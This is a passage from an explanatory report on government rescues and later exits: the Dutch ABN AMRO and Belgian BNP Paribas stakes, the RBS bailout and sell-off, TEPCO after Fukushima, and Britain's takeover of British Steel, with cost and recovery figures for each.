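The Dutch state holds its ABN AMRO shares through a foundation, NL Financial Investments (NLFI), which manages them at arm's length from the finance ministry. NLFI advises the finance minister on when to sell, but the minister decides. NLFI needed the minister's approval even to take part in ABN AMRO's share buyback in March 2026, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Staatsdeelnemingen Fortis en ABN AMRO* (2026).

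The minister's stated policy is to return the whole bank to the market as soon as he responsibly can. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, he said the timing of each sale depends on the share price, investors' interest, market conditions and the periods in which trading is allowed. This policy lets the state avoid selling in a panic, but it sets no deadline for completing the sales.

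NLFI sells depositary receipts, which give investors the same financial rights as ordinary shares. A private foundation issues the receipts and can temporarily restrict their voting rights if someone makes a hostile bid, according to Portfolio's *Teljesen kiszáll a holland állam az egykor Magyarországot is megjárt bankból* (2026). The bank therefore has some protection against an unwanted buyer even after the state leaves.

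After the listing, NLFI first sold large blocks of receipts to professional investors, which reduced the state's stake from 70% to 63% and then to 56%. In 2023 NLFI began selling small amounts over many months, with a secret minimum price, and the stake fell below half that year. When the stake dropped below a third in May 2025, the state lost the right to approve new share issues and large deals in advance.

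The minimum price prevented very cheap sales, but it could not help NLFI decide when to wait. In the programme that began in November 2023, NLFI sold about 78 million receipts for €1.17 billion (minister's letter, Rijksoverheid, 2024), or about €15 each. Between September 2025 and July 2026, it sold 80.7 million for €2.46 billion (NLFI, 2026), or about €30 each. By October 2026, the price was almost €42.

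On 7 October 2026 NLFI announced a fifth programme, to cut the state's stake from 20.7% to 10.5%. According to DAS INVESTMENT's *Niederlande wollen Staatsanteil an ABN Amro nahezu halbieren*, the agreement that gives NLFI special information about the bank ends once the stake falls below 10%. The target would therefore leave the state just enough shares to keep the agreement in force.

### Belgium's shares in BNP Paribas

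Belgium took payment in BNP Paribas shares, which made it the French bank's largest shareholder. It also kept a quarter of Fortis Bank, which it sold to BNP Paribas in 2013 for €3.25 billion. It sold about €2 billion of its BNP Paribas shares in 2017. In February 2023 it put a third of its remaining shares, worth about €2 billion, up for sale, according to trend's *Belgien verkauft Aktien von BNP Paribas für zwei Mrd Euro*. That sale was to leave it with 5.1% of the bank. The stake has since risen to 5.7%, probably because BNP Paribas has bought back and cancelled some of its shares.

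In 2025 the government considered selling its remaining BNP Paribas shares to create a defence fund but chose instead to sell 20% of Belfius, another bank it had rescued. NTV's *Türkiye'yle de bağı var. Dev bankanın ikinci en büyük hissedarı ayrılıyor* (2026) reports that some members of the five-party coalition want to sell the BNP Paribas shares next. In June the finance minister, Jan Jambon, said that owning a bank was not a core task of government. But The Brussels Times' *Belgian government weighs eventual sale of €5.4 billion BNP Paribas stake* says no sale is expected soon.

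### What each state has recovered

| | Belgium | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Capital put into the bank | €9.4 billion | €21.7 billion |
| End of majority ownership | May 2009 | 2023 |
| Proceeds from sales | about €7 billion | €15.1 billion |
| Remaining shares, October 2026 | 5.7% of BNP Paribas | 20.7% of ABN AMRO |
| Value of those shares | about €5.4 billion | about €7 billion |

Belgium's sales and remaining shares together come to more than €12 billion, well above what it paid for the bank. This total excludes dividends, interest on the money it borrowed, and its stake in the company that took the bad credits. The result also depended on the performance of BNP Paribas, which Belgium did not control. A cash payment would have ended Belgium's involvement sooner, but the state would have missed the later rise in the shares.

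The Dutch account is more complete. Ministerie van Financiën's *Afronding verkoopprogramma ABN AMRO* (2026), a letter to parliament of 22 July, adds €6.4 billion of interest to the €21.7 billion of capital, for a total cost of €28.1 billion. The state had received €21.9 billion from sales and dividends, and its remaining shares were worth €6.4 billion, which put it about €0.3 billion ahead. Excluding interest and dividends, it was still €0.2 billion behind and needed to sell the remaining shares at €39.10 each to recover its capital.

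Zonebourse's *L'Etat néerlandais va encore réduire sa participation dans ABN Amro* (2026) gives a share price of €41.90 on 7 October, which would put the state ahead on both measures if it could sell all its remaining shares at that price. Reaching that point took eighteen years and a strong rise in European bank shares. The minister wrote that the state had bought the bank to protect the financial system, not to make a return. That fairly describes the 2008 purchase, but it is a weaker reason for still owning a fifth of a profitable bank in 2026.

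Analysts at ING think speculation about a takeover of ABN AMRO could revive once the Dutch state holds less than 20%. According to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and the Belgian bank KBC have all looked at ABN AMRO in recent years, though no talks have been confirmed. If BNP Paribas bought it, the Belgian and Dutch parts of Fortis's bank would again have a single owner, and the Belgian state would be one of that owner's shareholders.

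## Royal Bank of Scotland, 2008 to 2025

The Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which had led the purchase of ABN AMRO, ran out of cash in October 2008, days after Belgium and the Netherlands divided Fortis. The British government bought most of its shares but left the rest with private shareholders. The government put in £45.5 billion, sold its last shares in May 2025 and got back about £35 billion. Under state ownership RBS shrank by about two thirds and left global investment banking, while its ordinary banking business stayed open. It is now called NatWest.

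### A bank that doubled in a year

By 2008 RBS had more than 40 million customers and operated in over 50 countries. Its assets had risen from £703 billion at the end of 2006 to £1.6 trillion a year later, mostly because it had added ABN AMRO to its accounts. These figures come from *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011), a report by the bank's regulator, the Financial Services Authority.

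RBS paid €22.6 billion in cash for its part of ABN AMRO. It borrowed most of the money and, by the regulator's estimate, had to repay €12.3 billion within a year. The takeover was contested, so ABN AMRO handed over only "two lever arch folders and a CD", and RBS knew little about what it was buying.

On paper, RBS had enough capital. At the end of 2007 its tier 1 capital, the better-quality kind, was 7.3% of its risk-weighted assets, and the minimum was 4%. Risk-weighted assets are the total of a bank's loans and investments, with safer ones counting for less. But the rules gave very low weights to securities that banks held for trading. RBS had about £470 billion of these, backed by roughly £2.3 billion of core capital, or 49 pence for every £100. In 2008 it lost £12.2 billion trading loans and mortgage securities. Under the stricter rules that regulators agreed in 2010, its capital ratio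 would have been about 2%, below the new minimum of 4.5%.

RBS also relied heavily on loans that it had to renew every day. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, lenders stopped offering RBS longer loans, and then many refused to lend to it even overnight. On 7 October the Bank of England began to supply emergency cash, which RBS needed until mid-December.

The bank lost £40.7 billion in 2008, but £32.6 billion of this came from writing down intangible assets, mainly the premium it had paid for other companies. Only £8.1 billion reduced the capital that regulators counted. The Financial Services Authority concluded that the loss alone did not explain the failure. Lenders had withdrawn their money because they feared further losses, and RBS went on to write off or set aside £14.1 billion for bad loans in 2009 and £9.1 billion in 2010. Part of that damage came from the recession,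 which the failure of banks such as RBS had helped to cause.

The regulator had supervised RBS, so it was partly judging its own work. It admitted paying too little attention to banks' capital and cash, and that RBS had not needed its approval to buy ABN AMRO. It reached a settlement with Johnny Cameron, the former chairman of the investment bank, but did not think it could win a case against any other senior manager. Poor commercial judgment was not in itself a breach of its rules.

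### Buying shares and keeping the listing

On 13 October, the government announced that it would provide up to £20 billion of new capital to RBS, although the Treasury could have taken over the whole bank under the Act it had used for Northern Rock. RBS offered £15 billion of ordinary shares to investors. They bought only 0.24% of them, worth about £36 million, and the Treasury bought the rest with public money.

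The government wanted to keep RBS on the London Stock Exchange so that it could return the bank to private owners quickly, as the National Audit Office's *The first sale of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland* (2017) explains. It therefore kept its holding of ordinary shares below 75%. When RBS needed more money in 2009, the Treasury bought non-voting "B" shares.

| Date | What the Treasury did | New money | State's share of the bank |
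|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2008 | bought ordinary shares | £15 billion | 57.9% |
| October to December 2008 | bought preference shares | £5 billion | unchanged |
| April 2009 | exchanged the preference shares for ordinary shares | none | 70.3% |
| December 2009 | bought B shares | £25.5 billion | 84.4% |

The preference shares would have paid the Treasury 12%, or £600 million, a year. The Treasury gave up this income when it exchanged them for a larger stake in the bank. Unlike Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, RBS therefore never had to draw public money to pay the government dividends. But the exchange also left the British public with more of the risk that RBS's share price would fall.

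RBS's old shareholders did better than Northern Rock's because the government chose a rescue that let them keep their shares. At the end of 2011 the state's stake was worth about £20 billion, which implies that private investors' shares were worth about £4 billion. RBS was not obviously the healthier bank, since it too had survived on emergency loans.

The Treasury supported RBS in two other ways. Under the Asset Protection Scheme, it insured some of the bank's loans and investments against exceptional losses. RBS paid £2.5 billion in fees before leaving the scheme in 2012. The Treasury also promised £8 billion of extra capital if the bank needed it. The Treasury earned £1.28 billion from this commitment, which ended in 2013, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*.

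### The state as an arm's-length shareholder

In November 2008 the Treasury set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI) to manage its bank shares. UKFI had to act as a commercial investor, protect the value of the shares and plan their sale. It discussed strategy with RBS as a large shareholder would, but the bank's board ran the business. UKFI could not sell any shares without the Treasury's approval. The Treasury also set UKFI's budget and approved its board members.

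Its successor, UK Government Investments (UKGI), took over the work in March 2018. At NatWest's annual meeting in April 2025, UKGI voted for every resolution except one (UKGI, 2025). It did not vote on whether to let the bank buy back shares from the Treasury, a deal in which the state would have been on both sides.

Ministers still pressed RBS directly. In 2009 they required it to lend more to households and businesses as a condition of the asset insurance. In December 2011 the Chancellor, George Osborne, said the investment bank should shrink further. The following month the chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of almost £1 million after a political outcry. Lending more to British customers was compatible with shrinking the investment bank, but it used capital that RBS was struggling to rebuild.

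UKFI's close involvement with the bank also made the shares harder to sell. UKFI took part in discussions about the bank's new strategy, which gave it information that other investors lacked, and it could not legally trade until that information became public or out of date. The Treasury also avoided selling just before budgets or regulatory announcements, to protect its reputation as a seller. After allowing for these limits and the bank's results, UKFI found only four periods in the financial year 2015–16 when it could sell.

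The National Audit Office thought the separation between UKFI and the Treasury was sometimes unclear. The two often advised ministers jointly, which made it hard to tell their views apart. The investment bank Rothschild advised the Treasury on whether to start selling RBS, then worked for UKFI on the sale.

### How RBS gave up its riskiest business

In June 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards recommended that the government study splitting RBS into a good bank and a bad one, as it had done with Northern Rock. The Treasury published its conclusions that November. RBS kept its bad assets but separated them in an internal "bad bank", and the Treasury, UKFI and the Bank of England welcomed the plan. Private shareholders therefore continued to share the losses on the old loans, unlike at Northern Rock.

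RBS's risk-weighted assets fell by two thirds in eight years, from £696 billion at the end of 2008 to £429 billion in 2013 and £228 billion in 2016. The bank sold some of the assets and reduced its lending.

The 2008 figures included all of ABN AMRO, even the parts that belonged to RBS's partners, so part of the fall came from separating the Dutch state's share in 2010. But later rules gave some assets a higher risk weight, which made the bank's shrinkage look smaller than it was.

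Total assets, a cruder measure, show the same trend. *UK Government Sells Final NatWest Shares at £10.5bn Loss*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, puts them at about £2.2 trillion in 2008 and £708 billion by the time the state sold its last shares. It also reports that the bank had left global investment banking, where it had made its largest trading losses.

Managers had expected a gentler and more profitable recovery. The table compares their 2009 plan with what happened, in billions of pounds.

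| | Plan for 2013 | Actual 2013 | Actual 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted assets | 475 | 429 | 228 |
| Required capital | 38 | 51 | 31 |
| Operating profit | 9.1 | −2.3 | 3.7 |
| Net profit | 6.5 | −9.0 | −7.0 |

In the 2009 plan, RBS needed capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. By 2013 it needed about 12%, and by 2016 more than 13%. Each risky loan or trade therefore tied up more of the shareholders' money and earned a lower return on it. Low interest rates and weak economic growth also reduced profits.

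RBS would probably have shrunk under private owners too, since all large banks faced tougher rules. State ownership made it easier for the bank to survive while it shrank. RBS lost more than £50 billion over nine consecutive years, more than the public had put in, and paid no ordinary dividend until 2018. Private investors had refused to supply new capital in 2008, so it is hard to see who else would have paid for such a long run-down.

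RBS is the clearest case so far of a firm giving up the activity that had endangered it and staying open after a takeover. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, by contrast, kept guaranteeing mortgages on a larger scale than before. But RBS took years to reduce its trading, and the risk of the assets it sold passed to their buyers.

The smaller bank was also worth less, so making RBS safer conflicted to some extent with recovering the public's money. In May 2015 UKFI officials noted that the government was unlikely to recover all it had paid for its shares, because RBS would be smaller and earn less in future.

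### The first sale and a three-year wait

UKFI did not consider recommending a sale until 2014, mainly because the bank's future was uncertain. That February the new chief executive, Ross McEwan, announced a long-term strategy, and investors became more interested. The shares briefly traded above 400 pence in December. After the May 2015 general election, the Chancellor said in his annual speech at the Mansion House in London that the government would begin to sell.

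UKFI asked 116 investors whether they might buy shares in RBS, which was still mostly owned by the British public. Only 42% said yes, and hedge funds were more interested than long-term investors. Many wanted RBS to settle its court cases first. One of its main opponents was FHFA, the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which was suing RBS over mortgages.

On 3 August 2015, nearly seven years after the rescue, UKFI offered shares to professional investors once the stock market had closed. It sold 630 million of them at 330 pence each, raising £2.1 billion and reducing the state's share of the bank to 72.9%. Several investment banks ran the sale and charged a nominal £1, partly in the hope of winning better-paid work later.

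The share price fell below 330 pence in September and averaged 234 pence in early 2017. Legal costs had grown, and a Bank of England stress test had exposed weaknesses in the bank's capital. RBS was also struggling to dispose of Williams & Glyn, a business that European state aid rules required it to give up. In November 2016 the Chancellor said further share sales were unlikely until such problems were settled.

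The government sold more shares in June 2018, at about 271 pence each, and raised £2.5 billion. This left it with 62.4% of the bank, the holding recorded in the National Audit Office's *The return of Lloyds Banking Group to private ownership*.

### The end of state ownership

From 2021 the government sold its shares in two ways that did not require a large offering. NatWest bought blocks of its own shares from the Treasury, spending £5.8 billion in five purchases between March 2021 and November 2024. The Treasury also hired a broker to sell small amounts on the stock market at the current price, a method known as a "dribble out" (UKGI, *NatWest Group*). These sales began in August 2021 and raised over £13.2 billion, according to HM Treasury's *EST letter to TSC on NatWest Exit* (2025).

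The state's stake fell below half in 2022. The trade publication FStech's *UK government completes exit from NatWest after 17-year bailout* reports that the state still held 38% in December 2023 but less than 1% by May 2025. The previous government had planned to sell shares to the general public. Ministers who took office in 2024 cancelled the sale because small investors would have expected a discount, which might have cost hundreds of millions of pounds. The broker sold the last shares on 30 May 2025.

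### Whether the purchase price should have mattered

The government had paid an average of 502 pence a share, or 499 pence after a payment it received on its preference shares. The first sale, at 330 pence, therefore lost about £1.1 billion. The National Audit Office calculated that the government needed 625 pence a share to break even after interest on the money it had borrowed, which raised the loss to £1.9 billion.

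Critics attacked the timing as well as the loss. The International Business Times' *Loss on Government's RBS stake sale almost doubles to £1.9bn* reported that the shares had dropped 8% in three days and were at a low for the year. The government faced no deadline and could have waited to see whether the price recovered.

The Chancellor had already argued that the price paid in the crisis was irrelevant, because the government had bought the shares to protect the economy and the price could not affect the bank's future profits. UKFI's officials agreed. On this view, the government should have asked only whether the shares were likely to gain more than the interest it could save by selling them and borrowing less.

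The auditors judged that the sale "achieved value for money". Investors wanted 2.4 times as many shares as UKFI offered, and the price was only 2.3% below the market, whereas advisers had expected a discount of 4% to 7%. The price also fell within the advisers' estimates of the bank's value, though these ranged from 177 to 488 pence. Even the highest estimate was below the purchase price, so waiting to break even meant expecting the shares to exceed every estimate.

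The auditors judged only how well UKFI had carried out one sale, not whether the rescue or the bank's restructuring had been worthwhile. Lord Bates, a minister, nevertheless quoted their verdict in the House of Lords to defend the 2018 sale, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Royal Bank of Scotland* (2018). The earlier sale had used the same method, but at a price about a fifth higher.

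Later prices allow a rough test of whether the government gained by waiting to sell. It sold shares at 330 pence in August 2015. At the auditors' interest rate of 3.7% a year, that was worth about 366 pence by June 2018, when the government accepted 271 pence in a second sale. About 7.5 billion of the original shares then remained, and they brought in about £20.2 billion from sales and £4.9 billion in dividends. This was roughly 334 pence per share, almost the same as in 2015, but the state received it years later.

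The Chancellor's argument holds up well on these figures, although nobody could have known them in 2015. The figures are averages, and the share price rose towards the end, so the last shares did better than those the government sold in 2021.

### What the rescue cost the public

The government put £45.5 billion into RBS and received £34.98 billion, a cash shortfall of about £10.5 billion. Sales brought in £24.8 billion, dividends £4.9 billion and fees £3.8 billion. RBS paid another £1.5 billion to cancel a special share that had given the Treasury extra rights to dividends. The fees paid for insurance and a promise of further capital, so whether they should count as recovered money is debatable. Without them, the shortfall was about £14.3 billion.

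Interest changes the result much more. The government had to borrow the £45.5 billion and waited many years for most of it to come back. The next table shows, in billions of pounds, what the payments in each direction would have been worth if they had earned interest until May 2025. It dates fees, dividends and the broker's sales to the midpoints of the periods in which the Treasury received them.

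| Interest rate | Money put in | Money received | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
| 2% a year | 62 | 38 | 24 |
| 3.7% a year | 81 | 42 | 39 |

The highest rate is the average the government paid on new borrowing in the two financial years of the rescue. If it later refinanced some of that debt more cheaply, the true cost would be lower, so the table also includes 2%. Either way, the usual figure of £10.5 billion leaves out more than half the cost.

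The reported profit on the rescue of Lloyds Banking Group, in which the state held up to 43%, is also overstated because it excludes the cost of borrowing. FStech puts that profit at £900 million on £20.3 billion when the government sold its last shares in 2017.

In a statement to Parliament reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government defended the result by saying that failing to act would have cost far more than £10.5 billion. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, thinks this is almost certainly true. The claim is easy to believe given RBS's size, even with interest included. Besides collapse, another conceivable alternative was a rescue in which the bank's bondholders also took losses. This would have cost the public less, but it might have frightened lenders to other banks in the middle of a panic.

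## Taking over industrial firms: TEPCO since 2012 and British Steel since 2025

In July 2012 Japan took control of Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), whose Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant had suffered three meltdowns the year before. In April 2025 Britain took control of British Steel, whose Chinese owner was about to shut its blast furnaces. TEPCO owed more to the people it had harmed than it could pay, and British Steel was losing money and running out of iron ore, but neither firm had faced a run like those at Northern Rock and Fortis. The Japanese state still held a majority of TEPCO's votes when the company restarted a reactor in January 2026, and Britain nationalized British Steel outright in July 2026.

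### The bill for Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. About 160,000 people fled, and some areas are still unlivable, according to Yamaguchi's *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive* (2026).

Japan's 1961 nuclear liability law makes the operator pay for all damage from an accident, without limit and regardless of fault. The law has an exception for extraordinary natural disasters, but the government refused to apply it to TEPCO. The required insurance covered ¥120 billion, little more than 1% of the cost now expected for compensation alone. Official estimates of the accident's total cost rose from ¥11 trillion in 2013 to ¥21.5 trillion in 2016 and ¥23.4 trillion in 2023.

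| Cost, 2023 estimate | ¥ trillion | Main source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to victims | 9.2 | TEPCO, other power companies and their customers |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |
| Cleaning contaminated land | 4.0 | profit from selling the state's TEPCO shares |
| Storing contaminated soil | 2.2 | the state, from energy taxes |

### The argument over bankruptcy

Many people in Japan opposed a rescue of TEPCO and thought it should go bankrupt, as Japan Airlines had. The airline entered court reorganization in 2010 and kept flying. Under the same process, TEPCO's shareholders would lose everything, its lenders would lose part of their money, and its power stations would keep running under new owners.

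The main objection was that the victims were also creditors and ranked below bondholders. TEPCO had about ¥5 trillion of bonds, and Japanese electricity law gave bondholders first claim on its assets. Suppose a company is worth 8 and owes 5 to bondholders, 4 to banks and 6 to victims. The bondholders take 5 first. The remaining 3 covers 30% of the 10 owed to banks and victims, so the victims receive 1.8 of their 6. TEPCO's victims might also have waited years for payment, because nobody knew in 2011 how large the claims would be.

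The government also had to keep electricity flowing to the Tokyo region. If TEPCO had gone bankrupt, fuel suppliers could have demanded cash, and contractors at the wrecked plant, who were also creditors, could have stopped work. TEPCO was also Japan's largest issuer of corporate bonds, so officials feared that a default would make borrowing harder for other power companies.

These were good reasons to keep the power stations and the clean-up going, but the state could have done that without protecting every lender. It could have paid the victims itself and then put TEPCO through a reorganization, with emergency funding for the plant. Ministers would then have had to ask openly for a great deal of tax money. Under the rescue they chose, the bondholders lost nothing and the old shareholders kept their shares, though their stake in the company became much smaller.

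### How the victims are paid

In 2011 Japan's parliament created a state-backed fund, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation. On 31 July 2012 the fund paid TEPCO ¥1 trillion, about $13 billion at the time, for new shares with just over 50% of the votes. It could convert some of its other shares to raise its voting share above two thirds. TEPCO stayed on the stock exchange, as the Royal Bank of Scotland had.

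The government provides the compensation money separately, by giving the fund special bonds that the fund exchanges for cash as claims come in. The fund passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the victims. Because TEPCO records the money as a grant, not a loan, paying compensation does not make the company insolvent.

The state is supposed to get this money back over several decades. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear power companies pay the fund an annual contribution, which the fund passes on to the treasury. The other companies' customers therefore pay for part of an accident they had nothing to do with. The official justification is that the fund also insures those companies against a future accident of their own. TEPCO pays an extra contribution, which depends on its profits and can fall to zero in a bad year. The state bears the interest on what it borrowed.

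A government panel estimated in 2016 that TEPCO would need about ¥500 billion a year for some 30 years to cover compensation and dismantling. According to a Nikkei estimate relayed by the Greek news site Newsbeast, TEPCO has put the gain from running one reactor, mostly from buying less imported fuel, at about ¥100 billion a year, or about a fifth of the yearly need.

The state had taken over TEPCO, and the plan for paying the victims of the nuclear disaster the company had caused depended on TEPCO running its other reactors. The company's first recovery plan, in 2012, assumed that the huge Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the opposite coast would begin to restart in 2013.

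### What closed and what restarted

TEPCO permanently closed all six reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and later decided to close the four at neighbouring Fukushima Daini. That left the seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, with a combined capacity of 8.2 gigawatts. The first of these restarted in January 2026, thirteen years later than planned.

Much of the delay came from the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan set up in September 2012 to separate safety decisions from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The authority approved the design of units 6 and 7 in 2017. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures, including an employee's use of a colleague's pass to enter the control room, and it did not lift the ban until December 2023. Each year without a running reactor made it harder for TEPCO to repay the state, so the delay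 is fair evidence that a regulator can act against the government's interests as an owner.

By custom, a restart also needs local consent. In December 2025 the assembly of Niigata, the prefecture where the plant stands, backed its governor's decision to consent.

Unit 6 restarted on 21 January 2026, and an alarm stopped it almost at once. Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* attributes the alarm to an incorrect setting. TEPCO restarted the unit on 9 February, but another alarm in March interrupted its power output for eight days. The Nuclear Regulation Authority cleared the reactor after final checks, and commercial operation began on 16 April, as The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* reports.

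Unit 7 still lacks a facility that would keep the reactor under control after a terrorist attack. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO said it would revise the construction schedule because some concrete had set unevenly, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) puts the reactor's delay at more than a year. Unit 6 is allowed to run without its own facility only until September 2029, so it may have to stop again.

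Critics of the restart say other work should have come first. Niigata had asked the national government for progress on seven matters, including escape routes and shelters. By November 2026 workers had not finished improvements at any of 88 places on the evacuation routes, and projects had begun at 24 of about 50 planned shelters (日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発の再稼働で新潟県が確認した7項目、国が進捗を報告 避難路88か所は完了なし* (2026)). Storage is also a problem, because unit 6's spent fuel pool is 88% full and Japan has no permanent place for the waste. The plant's general manager, Takeyuki Inagaki, told Yamaguchi that without a solid plan "our power generation will stall sooner or later".

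Supporters reply that Japan needs the electricity, particularly during an oil crisis, and that reactors burn no imported gas or coal. Only 15 of Japan's 54 reactors have restarted. TEPCO has added filtered vents and devices to prevent hydrogen explosions, both lessons from Fukushima. These are stronger reasons for Japan to run reactors than for TEPCO to operate them. The state could have moved Kashiwazaki-Kariwa to another company, but TEPCO would then have needed another source of profit to pay for the accident.

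### The price of leaving TEPCO

In 2014 TEPCO and the fund planned the fund's gradual exit. Under the plan, the fund could begin reducing its voting share to below half after a review in 2016, and it would sell its last shares in the early 2030s. The state kept control after the review, later plans postponed the decision again, and the fund had sold no shares when unit 6 restarted.

The government expects profit on the shares to cover the ¥4 trillion cost of cleaning contaminated land. The fund paid ¥1 trillion for them, so it would have to sell them for about ¥5 trillion. Investors would pay that much only if TEPCO were very profitable, and its profits depend on the reactors. If the state sells early at a low price, it will have to find the clean-up money elsewhere. Until it sells, it owns a nuclear operator that its own regulator must judge.

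### Two furnaces at Scunthorpe

British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, in eastern England, have the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. The furnaces make iron from ore, and the works then turn the iron into steel. Blast furnaces are built to run continuously and are costly and complicated to restart once they cool. Electric arc furnaces, the main alternative, melt scrap, need fewer workers and emit less carbon, but some grades of steel are harder to make in them at a reasonable cost.

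Britain created British Steel through nationalization in 1967 and privatized it in 1988. The company became insolvent in 2019 while a private equity firm owned it, and the state spent about £600 million keeping it running until the Chinese group Jingye bought it in 2020. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026).

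Jingye promised to invest £1.2 billion, but British Steel has made losses since 2021. From January 2023 Jingye and the government discussed public money for electric arc furnaces. In September 2023 British Steel asked for £744 million. On 24 March 2025 the government made a final offer of £500 million, and Jingye rejected it the next day, saying it was too low and came with onerous conditions. Jingye said British Steel was losing £700,000 a day and that it might close the blast furnaces as early as June.

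On 28 March officials advised ministers to let the closure go ahead, writing that there was "no affordable solution to maintain steel-making at Scunthorpe", and recommended helping the town cope with the job losses. In 2023 they had found that the national security case for keeping blast furnaces was "not substantiated".

Three days later the business department learned that orders for raw materials were being cancelled and cargoes diverted. The furnaces had only days' worth of stock above the minimum. The government offered to buy the materials itself, but by 10 April it had no agreement with Jingye. Officials had been willing to accept an orderly closure, but ministers now faced a sudden one and had a few days to prevent it.

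### Control without ownership

Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025, during its Easter break, and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in one day. The Act lets the business secretary give a steelmaker in England instructions to keep it from shutting down. That day he ordered British Steel to keep the furnaces running, report daily and let officials in. Jingye still owned all of British Steel, but the government barred its representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts.

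In practice, the intervention at Scunthorpe resembled the conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, except that their boards had consented and their regulator already had its legal powers. For Scunthorpe, the state wrote a law for one company and used it the same day. The department's most senior official had no time to check whether the plan was feasible or good value, so the minister had to order it formally in the public interest.

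The rescue nearly failed anyway. On 25 April the works were one day from falling to the minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and the ship carrying more did not arrive until the 30th. By then British Steel had new managers and had withdrawn its plan for redundancies. By the end of January 2026 the government had issued 17 instructions, covering the furnaces, safety, staff and money.

Ministers had promised to repeal the Act as soon as possible. Officials expected a final decision on ownership by the end of July 2025, but it came about a year later.

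### £1.3 million a day

By 31 January 2026 the rescue had cost £377 million. Of this, £209 million went on raw materials, £57 million on wages, £32 million on energy and only about £1 million on new investment. The department avoided projects that might be useless once it chose a long-term plan. That saved money, but the plant was old, and steel production fell short of the weekly target almost every week. In May 2025 an eruption of molten steel injured an employee.

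The government was spending more each day than Jingye had said it was losing. The figures are not quite comparable, because the government also had to rebuild stocks that had nearly run out, but it had clearly not made the business cheaper to run.

The money was legally a loan. In April 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that all £484 million provided so far was recoverable, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *British Steel* (2026). The auditors had found no interest rate, no repayment schedule and no sign that British Steel could repay. They also reported a forecast that its debts would exceed its assets by £866 million in June 2026, so the government's right to repayment is worth little.

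### Was it worth keeping the furnaces lit?

The best official evidence for the rescue is a January 2025 estimate of how closure would affect the area. In a reasonable worst case, about 10,000 people would lose their jobs, 3,000 of them at Scunthorpe, and the local economy would lose £802 million of output over five years. Officials thought £253 million of public support could reduce the lost output to about £302 million. By mid-June 2026 the government had put more than twice the £253 million into British Steel, and keeping the furnaces running still required money every day.

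But the estimate covers only the local economy. British Steel is Britain's only maker of railway track and supplies 80% of the track needed by Network Rail, the public body that runs the railways. The department thought that a shutdown would cost Network Rail £300 million over two years. The cost would be temporary because Network Rail had stockpiled about a year's supply and could buy from European makers. The value of being able to make steel from ore in a war or a trade dispute is much harder to estimate, and officials had doubted that value before the crisis.

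Trade unionist Charlotte Brumpton-Childs told MPs that the cost of not saving the works would have been "unfathomable" (Young, 2026, *GMB warns MPs cost of not saving British Steel would have been*). Peter Kyle, business secretary in July 2026, argued that without the furnaces Britain would be at the mercy of international markets.

The stronger defence is that the government could still close the furnaces later, but might never be able to reopen them. Ministers had said they needed time for a full assessment of steelmaking and national security. Nationalization came 460 days after the emergency law, which at £1.3 million a day comes to about £600 million. Paying to delay the decision makes sense if the government uses the time to make it. But the security assessment was still unfinished in December 2025, and the auditors concluded that the department had intervened without a clear exit strategy.

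The likely long-term plan makes the price harder to justify. British Steel's chief executive told MPs in March 2025 that electric arc furnaces were the company's only viable route. If he is right, the state has been paying to keep two furnaces running that it will eventually close. It might still gain if this allows the works to keep their customers and workers until the new furnaces are ready, but nobody had ordered those furnaces.

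### From emergency control to ownership

In May 2026 the government introduced a bill allowing it to nationalize steel companies where the public interest required it. The bill became law on 15 July, and the state took British Steel's shares the next day. Ministers made the transfer outside working hours, and the rules for it took effect before Parliament had seen them. A minister apologized for this but said that commercial and diplomatic sensitivities had made it necessary (Westminster Brief's *British Steel*).

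Jingye demanded full compensation for its investment. An independent assessor will decide whether it gets any, and Kyle said it might get none, according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye*. Shares in a company with such a large deficit may well be worthless, as Northern Rock's were. But Jingye also claims that British Steel owed it almost £1 billion as a creditor, and it has begun a claim under an international treaty, according to a press article reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China* reports that China's government accused Britain of taking the company by force and warned that investors would lose confidence.

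Ownership gave the government the power to decide the future of the works, but two months later it still could not say what it would do with them. In September 2026 the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) put the funding by 18 June at £555 million, excluding the cost of advisers, and found no credible plan for making the company cover its costs. The committee's deputy chair, Clive Betts, welcomed the decision to save British Steel but said it was only the beginning. The government replied that it had appointed a new board and chair, and that the company would need both public and private investment (Eastern Eye's *How long can taxpayers keep British Steel afloat without a long-term plan?*).

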